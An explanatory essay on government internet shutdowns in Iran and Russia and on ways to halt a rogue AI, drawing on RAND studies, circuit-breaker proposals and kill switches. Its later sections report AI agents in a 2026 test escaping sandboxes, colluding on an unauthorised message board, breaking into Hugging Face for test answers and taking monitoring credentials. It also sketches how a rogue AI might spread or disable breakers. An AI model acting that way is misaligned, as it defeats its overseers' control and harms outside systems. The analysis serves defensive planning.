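Most of Iran's foreign traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A separate gateway at a research institute mainly serves universities (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, 2026). *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) counted 554 Iranian autonomous systems with machines visible from abroad in January 2026, but domestic operators depend on TIC for their foreign connections. The government can therefore cut off most foreign traffic through one company it owns, without having to get hundreds of companies to obey an order.

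A choke point makes a shutdown easy to carry out, but the shutdown also disrupts banks and ministries, which need a network too. Iran's solution is the National Information Network, a domestic internet that can keep working when the gateway closes. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* describes how it grew after 2011, when the government created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to manage the internet. The council and similar bodies used pressure and money to get data centres, search engines, messaging apps and exchange points built inside the country. They wanted a domestic substitute for every foreign service the authorities blocked. The video site Aparat, for example, replaced YouTube.

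Normally, Iranians use both networks and may not notice the difference. When TIC closes the gateway, a request to an Iranian bank can still travel from the customer's provider through a domestic exchange point to a data centre in Iran, but a request to a server in Germany stops at the gateway. Users complained of poor service and heavy censorship on the domestic network, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). But the domestic network spares the state much of the disruption that a complete blackout would cause.

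### From withdrawn routes to discarded packets

Iran's government cut nearly the whole country off from the global internet in November 2019 and twice more in 2026. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* covers the first two shutdowns. IODA, a Georgia Tech project, monitors outages from outside the affected countries.

| | November 2019 | January 2026 | February to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
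| Occasion | Protests over fuel prices | Protests over the cost of living | US and Israeli air strikes |
| Length | About a week | Nearly 20 days, the first 10 the most severe | 88 days |
| Method | Withdrawn routes and discarded packets | Discarded packets | Discarded packets |
| Outside connectivity left | About 5% | About 3% | About 1% |
| Domestic network | Mostly working | Down at first | Working |
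| Exemptions | Top politicians | Very few at first | Officials and allies, later approved businesses |

The connectivity figures come from different kinds of measurement, so the fall from 5% to 1% doesn't show that the later shutdowns were five times as thorough.

In 2019 some carriers withdrew their routes, as Egypt's had. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iran's address blocks with a route from the rest of the world fell from 85% to 55%. But the share was still 85% on 17 November, after the shutdown had begun, so carriers must also have been blocking traffic in other ways. IODA found large differences in how and when providers disconnected.

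In 2026 most of the routes stayed up, but TIC's gateway discarded the packets. For example, a packet sent from a server in Frankfurt to a computer in Shiraz would reach TIC, because every router on the way had a valid route to that address. TIC's router would then discard it without returning an error message, and the server would eventually time out. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka think TIC used null routes, which are instructions to a router to discard anything sent to certain addresses, though a firewall would have looked the same to their test messages.

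Discarding packets at a gateway lets a government make exceptions for one ministry, one company or one kind of traffic, whereas withdrawing a route cuts off a whole block of addresses. It also hides the shutdown from anyone who watches only the routing tables. Dainotti and colleagues could reconstruct Egypt's blackout from archives of BGP messages, but for Iran in 2026 the main change in those archives was the loss in January of nearly all IPv6 routes, which had carried less than 1% of the country's incoming traffic.

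The timing points to one central decision. In January the number of visible machines fell by 94% to 99% in state, commercial and mobile networks alike. When the government restored service on 26 May, measurements from five cities on three continents showed about 430 address blocks changing their response to test messages within the same 18 hours.

Iran's shutdown on 8 January was slower than Egypt's, despite central control of the network. Traffic took more than two hours to fall to almost nothing, compared with twenty minutes for the main drop in Egypt. The shutdown also took down the domestic network and the SIM cards that give favoured users unrestricted access. IODA reports that Project Ainita, a group working on internet access in Iran, took this as a sign of haste.

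The authorities were better prepared by the time the air strikes began on 28 February. According to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), the domestic network stayed active while the authorities cut global connections. They had rehearsed this during a shorter war with Israel in June 2025, cutting international traffic by about 90% without withdrawing routes.

### Who stayed online

The monitoring group NetBlocks called Iran's shutdown of February to May 2026 "the longest nationwide Internet shutdown in modern history", according to UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. Whether it was the longest depends on how one counts Libya's blackout of 2011, which *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) puts at nearly six months. Madory, who works for the internet traffic analysis company Kentik, adds that Iran has 15 times as many people as Libya had then,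 and considers Iran's shutdown arguably the largest that any government has imposed.

Most people had almost no access. SBS (2026) reported NetBlocks' estimate that connectivity stayed at around 1% of its pre-war level, and Cloudflare (2026) recorded traffic falling to well under 1%.

But the government let officials, state media figures and its allies stay online through "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access. In early March a government spokesperson said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found that a group of authorised accounts kept posting steadily on X while millions of people were offline.

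On 14 April the government announced Internet Pro, a scheme that gave state bodies and approved businesses unfiltered access (IODA, *From War to Sovereignty*, 2026). Mobile operators advertised it. Other people tried to share the exempt connections, and Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* reported a crackdown. At times a gigabyte of data cost about $7.50 in Tehran, roughly a hundred times the usual price.

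The exemptions made the shutdown a weaker barrier but probably helped it last. Madory argues that a growing list of exceptions can reduce the pressure on a government to reconnect everyone. A trader who can buy access has less reason to demand it for the rest of the country.

Some apparent leaks were not real ones. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 11,000 machines listed as Iranian, around 1% of the usual number, were still visible from abroad in late March and early April. Some belonged to the mobile networks' core equipment, the state backbone and TIC itself. Others were reachable only because their traffic never crossed the gateway. ArvanCloud, a company that stores copies of websites close to their users, received about 98% of its routes through foreign networks, so its continued visibility doesn't show that anybody inside Iran could reach the outside internet.

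The same researchers found another error in the counts. After each of the 2026 shutdowns, the number of visible machines rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, but most of the extra machines did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was answering messages sent to unused addresses, and scanners recorded each answer as a computer. The counts therefore greatly overstated Iran's connectivity after the shutdowns.

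### Satellite dishes and messages between phones

Virtual private networks helped millions of Iranians through the shutdown of June 2025. They were of little use in January 2026 because they need a path through the gateway, which let through only approved traffic. In 2019 some people used Toosheh, which sends news and other files to ordinary satellite television receivers, but nobody could use it to send messages out.

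A Starlink terminal can both send and receive data. It connects to a satellite, which passes the traffic to a ground station outside Iran, so the traffic never reaches TIC. Aceto and colleagues report that civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into the country since 2022, and that Starlink made its service free for Iranians in January 2026.

That is one terminal for every 1,800 of Iran's roughly 90 million people. Even if each had served a whole apartment block, the great majority would still have been offline. Possession is illegal, and a dish is hard to hide. The government also jammed the signals, which at times caused the loss of up to 80% of packets in some places but had little or no effect in others. These obstacles kept Starlink from replacing the ordinary internet, though some videos still got out of the country.

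The government takes the threat from Starlink seriously. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Cutting the electricity would be far more damaging, since the domestic network needs it too, and it might not stop Starlink, since a dish can run on a battery or a generator. Hakami's statement is good evidence that Iran's method works only on equipment the state can reach.

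Starlink also has a choke point, because the one company that runs it can switch off service to a region. Aceto and colleagues mention Ukraine as a case where dependence on Starlink has already proved risky. New satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones would remove the need for a dish, but the researchers found no reports of anyone using them in Iran in January.

Some Iranians used apps that pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. A message waits on one phone until another comes near, so it can cross a city without the internet. People downloaded Noghteha, an Iranian version of the app Bitchat, more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January. Noghteha is slow and may be dangerous for protesters. Several reports had found serious security flaws in Bitchat, and nobody had independently audited either app.

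### What the shutdowns cost

Estimates of the damage in 2019 ran from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. For 2026, Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice that. Over 88 days, direct losses would come to about $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion, and total losses to about $8 billion to $11 billion.

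These figures are rough. The 2019 estimates imply a loss of more than $125 million a day, which is higher than Kolahi's combined figure, although many more people presumably worked online by 2026. The two sets of estimates probably counted different things. The effects of the 2026 shutdown were also hard to separate from those of the air strikes, inflation and a US blockade of Iran's ports. But the communications minister said that about 10 million people relied on the internet for their jobs, so the domestic network did not protect the economy as a whole.

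The damage continued after the reopening. Two days later NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, but Kentik put traffic at only 40%, according to Associated Press. The first figure measures whether devices can connect, and the second how much data people send and receive. Cloudflare found that on 26 May, 91.6% of web requests from Iran came from Tehran. An influencer in Isfahan told Associated Press that he had lost much of his audience because of the months offline.

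The shutdown also may not have ended completely. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argues that Iran may be moving to a hybrid model, in which the authorities restore access gradually and unevenly. Many Iranians told reporters they feared another cut at any moment.

### Russia puts the switch inside the providers

Russia could not easily copy Iran because no single gateway carried its traffic. It had thousands of providers and many companies with their own connections abroad. Its Sovereign Internet Law, a set of amendments that took effect in November 2019, instead placed state-controlled equipment inside providers' networks. Supporters presented the law as protection in case the United States cut Russia off.

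The law requires providers to install state-supplied filtering devices, which the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. The devices inspect packets and can block or slow them based on their destination or service. If the regulator decides the network is under threat, it can also take over routing and tell providers which paths to use.

In the toy model used for Egypt, a complete blackout became unlikely if dozens of companies each decided whether to obey. Once the state's devices are in place, companies no longer make that decision. They have to obey only once, when they install the devices, and the regulator has years to check that they have done so. A country can therefore have many companies at its border and still have a kill switch, and a ranking based on the number of companies would not reflect this.

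In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the devices to slow down Twitter by targeting t.co, the address Twitter uses for shortened links. The rule matched any address containing those four characters, so it also slowed down microsoft.com and reddit.com. Because the devices are controlled centrally, a mistaken rule spreads across the country as quickly as a correct one.

The law also created a national copy of the DNS. If Russia lost contact with the root servers abroad, providers' resolvers could use the copy to find Russian websites. That is a sensible precaution, but whoever runs the copy can also remove or change entries for everyone who relies on it.

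The Russian government has tested the system in drills. In July 2023 it briefly cut connections to the outside world, and it may have run another test in February 2024. In December 2024 it isolated Chechnya and neighbouring regions in the North Caucasus for about a day. People there lost access to YouTube, Google and several messaging apps, and many virtual private networks failed.

The drills are evidence that Russia can isolate a region for a day, but much weaker evidence that it could isolate the whole country for months, as Iran did. A short test would not reveal problems that take a week to appear, such as software failing because it can't get updates or a licence check from a foreign server. The government also has an interest in announcing success.

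Most Russians have experienced the kill switch in a simpler form. From May 2025, regional authorities and mobile operators repeatedly shut down mobile data, often for hours and sometimes for days, while home broadband usually kept working. The shutdowns continued into 2026 and reached Moscow. Officials said the shutdowns were meant to protect people from Ukrainian drones, some of which use Russian mobile networks to navigate or to send pictures to their pilots.

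Taxi apps, card terminals and cash machines that relied on mobile data stopped working too. In September 2025 the government responded with a list of services that should stay available during a shutdown, including government portals, Russian social networks and online shops. Iran's exemptions are similar, but its white SIM cards keep particular people connected rather than particular services.

### Defence or control

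Both governments describe their shutdowns as defence. Iran's government said it was denying information to its enemies and limiting cyberattacks. These reasons have some merit, because pictures of a missile strike can help the attacker aim the next one, and a closed gateway blocks many intrusions from abroad.

The exemptions are the best evidence against the claim that Iran cut access to protect against hackers. Javadi Yeganeh, a sociologist at Tehran University whom Madory quotes, pointed out that officers and diplomats kept full access even though they seemed more likely targets than ordinary citizens. A government mainly worried about hackers would have disconnected those people first. In January 2026 the government had no war to use as an excuse. That shutdown coincided with a crackdown in which the authorities killed thousands of protesters, and it kept much of the evidence from leaving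 the country.

Russia has a stronger case that its mobile shutdowns are defensive, though operators have also shut down mobile data in regions far from the front. A drone controlled over a mobile connection can't be steered when the towers stop carrying data. But a drone that steers by satellite signals or by comparing the ground with a stored map is unaffected. As with the infected computers in Egypt, a shutdown stops only machines that still need instructions over the network.

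Controlling people is easier than stopping software. Iran's government could count its shutdown a success with 1% of connections still open, because the other 99% of people could not organise or publish online. Malicious software may need only one remaining connection. An infected laptop with a white SIM card would have been enough to carry commands into Iran, and the domestic network, which the government worked to keep running, could have spread the infection between Iranian computers. To stop that, the authorities would have had to close the exemptions and the domestic network as well, as they did for a few days in January.

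## Shutting down the global internet to stop a rogue AI

Suppose an AI system has copied itself to rented servers in Virginia, a university computing centre in Germany and a few thousand hijacked machines in Brazil and Japan. Its developer switches off the original, but the copies keep running, exchange messages and look for more computers. Cutting off one country, as the Egyptian and Iranian governments did, would leave most of the copies online. Some people have therefore suggested shutting down the whole internet.

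A rogue AI is a system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control. The idea got much more attention in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six to 12 months, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). Sceptics replied that OpenAI's agents were pursuing goals people had given them, and the computing professor Vishal Misra blamed "extremely lax" security. The point about goals is a fair objection to the word "rogue", but thousands of agents pursuing a badly chosen goal would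 be just as hard to switch off. AI models have copied themselves to other machines in tests, but nobody has publicly reported one that spread around the world.

### Three ways to stop the internet

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined whether the United States could shut down the global internet alone and at short notice. He took up the question because people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", as he put it in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026). He considered only an AI that had spread worldwide, or was about to, and that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

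One approach is for all the Tier 1 networks, the huge backbone companies that can reach the entire internet through free agreements with each other, to withdraw their BGP routes at about the same time. Nearly the whole internet would then become unreachable, even if smaller networks changed nothing. This would require persuading far fewer companies than persuading every autonomous system. Vermeer counts about 200,000 autonomous systems, more than twice the number in the routing table.

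But the United States would need control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at once, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based abroad. Controlling only the American ones might isolate the United States and leave the AI free everywhere else. He also expects monitoring systems to detect withdrawals on this scale and reverse or filter them automatically. This would be a serious obstacle for a government that had hacked the routers, but if the companies cooperated, their engineers could turn those systems off with little trouble. The AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

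A government could instead attack the certificates that some networks use to check that route announcements are genuine. Five regional registries are at the root of this system, which makes them potential choke points. But few networks use the full version of the system. In a 2022 survey of operators who had signed up to improve routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tried it.

Vermeer thinks DNS might be easier to shut down. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The shutdown would take effect slowly, because resolvers keep earlier answers and some network administrators keep their own copy of the root's records. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

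Even without DNS, the AI could use numerical addresses directly or keep its own list of names. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". Shutting it down would therefore hurt hospitals and banks much more than the AI, so it would be a poor way to stop the AI even if the United States could do it.

The last approach is to disconnect the equipment physically. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links between large companies. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all of this in time to matter. Closing the exchange points alone would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement.

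A smaller operation could still disrupt much of the internet, because a few exchange points, in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, carry a disproportionate share of traffic. Vermeer estimates that closing the top 10 to 20 exchange points and disabling important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The rest would continue over slower routes.

Vermeer concludes that an attack on routing or DNS might temporarily shut down the global internet, but only under conditions that would be hard to meet. None of the three methods would destroy the AI. The obstacles he describes resemble the 2010 objections about central control, rerouting and cost. Even a shutdown of the United States alone would be hard to enforce, according to Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025).

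Much of this pessimism depends on the assumption that the United States acts alone and without preparation. The main part of Egypt's shutdown took about twenty minutes to carry out, and Iran's in January 2026 took a little over two hours. Governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand might be able to take much of the world offline within a day, and Vermeer recommends such planning. The plan would be least reliable in countries where many companies run the international connections, such as the United States, and any country that refused to take part would give the AI a refuge.

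The harm would be enormous even if the plan worked. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military among the things that depend on the internet. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that losing digital infrastructure for days could make supply chains fail completely. In 2024 a faulty software update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, even though the internet kept working.

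### Nuclear pulses and hunting programs

One of the two other options Vermeer compared with the shutdown was exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. He estimated that exposing a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, the pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack. An internet shutdown is milder and can be reversed.

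Specialised AI programs would do less damage. Some would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control.

He suggests that defenders could release the hunting programs first and shut down the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, would contain the AI first, because hunting programs can't immediately cut it off from the equipment it needs. The AI can keep spreading during the hunt if the network stays up, but shutting the network down prevents the programs from reaching most of the machines where copies are hiding.

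### What disconnection would do to the AI

If the governments succeed and traffic between networks falls to almost nothing, a copy of the AI can no longer break into a distant company, move money, hire people online or join other copies in an attack. Each copy has only what it learned before the shutdown and what it can observe locally, so the copies' plans will gradually diverge. A model that is split across computers in different cities will stop or run very slowly.

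A real shutdown would let some traffic through, which would matter more for some of these activities than for others. To spread, the AI has to send its weights, which can be an enormous file, but it may need only a short message to coordinate. The table shows how long it would take to send 500 gigabytes of weights and a 1,000-character instruction, ignoring delays along the route.

| Connection | Copying the weights | Sending the instruction |
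|---|---|---|
| Fast fibre line (1 gigabit per second) | 67 minutes | Less than 0.0001 seconds |
| Slow link (1 megabit per second) | 46 days | 0.008 seconds |
| Telephone modem (56 kilobits per second) | 2.3 years | 0.14 seconds |

A leaky shutdown could therefore keep a large model from spreading while hardly affecting how existing copies coordinate. Preventing that spread is a better reason to close the biggest exchange points than silencing the AI. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks a partial shutdown could disrupt a rogue AI, though he expects the AI to keep spreading. Small models would still get through, and a large one could spread over the fast local networks inside a country or a data centre.

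A DNS shutdown might also take a day to have much effect. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, 1,000 copies would become 16,000 in that time, and disconnection would not remove any of them.

If the internet were shut down, every copy of the AI with chips and power would keep running. A copy inside a factory's network could still operate the machines there, and one inside a hospital could still alter the records. A copy could also follow instructions it had prepared in case it lost its connection, as one of Schneier's readers suggested attackers might do. Copies of the largest models would be in data centres, where somebody could switch them off by hand, but smaller models could survive on ordinary computers that nobody had thought to check.

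The shutdown would also hamper the people trying to find the copies. Engineers use the internet to compare what they have seen, send out fixes and inspect machines remotely. Vermeer notes that they would have to coordinate the AI's removal without the internet. Copies that had stopped sending traffic would also be harder to detect. The government could keep some lines open for the defenders, but a copy that got onto one of those lines could use it too. Iran's white SIM cards had the same weakness.

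Disconnection would mainly gain time, which would justify the disruption only if the defenders could use that time better than the AI could. That depends on preparations such as a separate communications network, a list of places to search and staff who can get there.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND had already found that experienced officials wanted such preparations and didn't have them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had different players, 50 in all. Seven were current or former senior government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis.

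In the first half, somebody has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second half, a week later, investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate or reveal their goals.

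The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A President couldn't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help.

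Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. After learning that the attacker was an AI, players in all four runs wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

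Players in every run wanted to switch off infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They asked for ways to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. Nobody had a list of what to disconnect first, a good estimate of the side effects, or an arrangement with the companies that make and run the equipment. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case the attackers had taken over the software.

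They lacked other basics as well:

- Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to talk to companies and allies.
- Finance, food supply and health care needed backup systems in case the main ones were beyond repair.
- The United States had no back channel to China for this kind of emergency.
- In two runs, players wanted a plan for speaking to the public. They could not agree on whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

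Many players thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible. That is weak evidence about real AI systems, because the scenario's writers had decided that the agents were everywhere. Vermeer also helped write the report on the exercise, so it isn't independent support for his later paper. The exercise is more useful as evidence about how people would choose a response. Players with years of government experience did not know which switches existed, and their choice depended on a question that took investigators a week to answer.

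### Breakers that trip by themselves

An automatic switch could act without waiting for officials, who might take too long to decide. In a September blog post, *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests fitting simple mechanical circuit breakers to the power inputs of important equipment. In an emergency, the breakers would trip automatically and cut the power to the internet, and so to AI. They would have no internet connection themselves. Rosenfeld contrasts this with other kill switches, which leave the decision to governments or companies, and invites others to help develop the design.

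The design has two advantages. An AI can't hack a mechanical breaker over the internet, and a breaker attached to the equipment would also cut off backup power. Cutting off backup power matters because, in two recent events, on-site backup kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026).

The trigger is much harder to design. A breaker without a network connection can't observe what an AI is doing in another city. It could respond to something it can measure locally, such as unusual power use, but a careful AI might stay below the threshold and an ordinary busy day might exceed it. It could instead wait for a signal over a separate line, but then someone would have to decide when to send it and protect the line from attackers.

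Gruetzemacher points to automatic breakers that already work. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. Prices, frequency and temperature are easy to measure, and engineers know from long experience which values are dangerous, but no comparable measurement exists for a rogue AI.

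Even a very accurate detector would have a problem with false alarms. Suppose it checks for a rogue AI once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It would shut down the internet by mistake about once every two years. To do so only once a century, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 53 million checks. The designers could require several alarms in a row, but that would delay the response and help little if the same unusual event caused all the alarms.

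If each breaker had its own trigger, a false alarm would take down only one site, but some breakers might fail to trip in a real emergency. A shared trigger would trip them all together, as the plan requires, but any mistake would also affect all of them.

OpenAI uses a compromise for its own systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), when its monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This lets people catch mistakes but stops them from delaying indefinitely. The rule is sensible when a mistaken pause would lose a company some work, but half an hour is very little time to investigate an alarm when the response would take hospitals and banks offline.

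Gruetzemacher would reserve automatic breakers mostly for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow, where a short interruption may solve the problem. He considers them generally unsuitable for a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure because false alarms would do so much harm. However, he thinks a breaker with an extreme threshold might be useful if an AI has already left people unable to respond effectively.

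He also wants a breaker to disconnect if anybody tampers with it, so that an AI couldn't protect itself by disabling the breakers. Rosenfeld's breakers would need this protection too, since an AI could pay or trick people into sabotaging them. But the same rule would let a saboteur disconnect a site by damaging its breaker, much as Schneier objected that attackers might use the switch in the 2010 proposals.

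Restarting would be slower than it was in Egypt, where operators had kept their equipment running. If the breakers had no remote control, workers would have to reset them by hand at thousands of sites, while phones and access systems that rely on the internet were down. Operators would have to bring services back gradually to avoid surges in traffic and power use, as Facebook's engineers did after the 2021 outage. Many companies could not restart until others had.

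Restoring the power would also bring back any copies of the AI stored on the machines. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the measures before removing the AI would recreate the situation before the shutdown. He recommends restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. Authorities could also restore the power first and leave the networks off until the checks were done. Data centre staff might complete these checks over days or weeks, but nobody could inspect every home and office computer. Those computers would have no breakers, so a small model on one of them could have kept running through the shutdown.

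## Stopping an AI where it runs: companies, data centres and chips

An internet shutdown would leave every copy of a rogue AI running. The alternative is to stop the model on the computers that run it. Michael Vermeer, whose RAND study was pessimistic about shutting down the global internet, is much more hopeful about this approach. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes him as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable." That works if somebody knows which cable to unplug, has the right to unplug it, and is willing to.

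### How concentrated frontier AI is

Thousands of companies provide internet access in the United States, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, depends on far fewer organisations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reports that dozens of highly advanced factories produce new AI computing hardware. Some stages of the supply chain depend largely on one company. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print their finest circuits.

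Only a few companies build the leading models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so rival governments can probably see who is doing it.

These choke points are more useful for slowing AI down over years than for stopping it in an emergency. Closing a chip factory doesn't affect the chips it has already sold, and a rogue AI that has already been trained needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train. An emergency response would depend on controlling existing chips, but governments have no complete list of where they are. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder. They cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power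 would grow tenfold in two years.

There are three places to stop a running model:

| Where | Who holds the control | Time to act after a decision | What a false alarm stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's serving system | The developer | Seconds to hours | One job, one model or all customers | The developer notices too late, or copies run elsewhere |
| The data centre's power or network | The building's operator | Minutes, if staff are on site | Everything in the building | Backup power, or work that moves to another site |
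| The chip | Whoever authorises it to run | Until the last authorisation expires | Every chip that relies on the same authority | Older chips without the feature, or a stolen key |

### Switching off the service

Most people who use a frontier model never have a copy of it. Their software sends a request to the developer's servers, which pass it to chips that hold the model's weights. An AI agent usually works the same way, sending the model a new request after each step to get its next instruction. If the developer stops responding to these requests, the agent stops mid-task, even if its own program is running on a laptop in another country.

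Businesses that use agents can buy a smaller version of this control. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to get into other systems.

In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, almost at once. Officials called the company at 1:15 on a Friday afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to take them down, citing a national security concern that they did not define, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) recounts. The company presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

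The models came back on 1 July after a 19-day suspension, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). The suspension frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries, and it may have been a false alarm. Several officials thought that an Amazon document describing the danger was misleading, and the capabilities it described were also present in OpenAI's top model. If those officials were right, Anthropic's customers lost their tools while a competitor still offered the same capabilities.

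### The July 2026 incident

Anthropic's developers could act quickly because somebody phoned and told them what to stop. A month later, OpenAI had to work out for itself what to stop. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, closed environments cut off from the internet. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Agents also got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

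The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except for the time on 13 July, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that stopping the test is unnecessary |
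| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over a shared server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last action at Hugging Face, after its security team cuts network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
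| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs of the test and links the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the main model's family has been shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face ended the AI agents' attack on its systems without knowing whose agents they were. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still could not identify the model behind them. Cutting network access protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days and broke further into OpenAI's network.

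OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, but it only started to do so five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the meantime, agents got into a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An AI with such credentials might be able to hide its activity from the people trying to stop it, so the controls for an emergency stop need to be out of the agents' reach.

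The delay before that alert was much longer. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the decision to stop the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the server problem in early July did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The people with the authority to stop the tests therefore lacked information that another team had.

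Finding every copy was slow too. OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own models, with full legal authority and plenty of engineers, and it found a stray version ten days after the alert. A government searching other people's computers might have the legal authority, but it would have none of OpenAI's other advantages.

### What OpenAI changed

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely, and that it paused AI training for two weeks after the incident. OpenAI's new monitors read a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a problem, and look for signs such as deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff then have up to half an hour to investigate before a pause.

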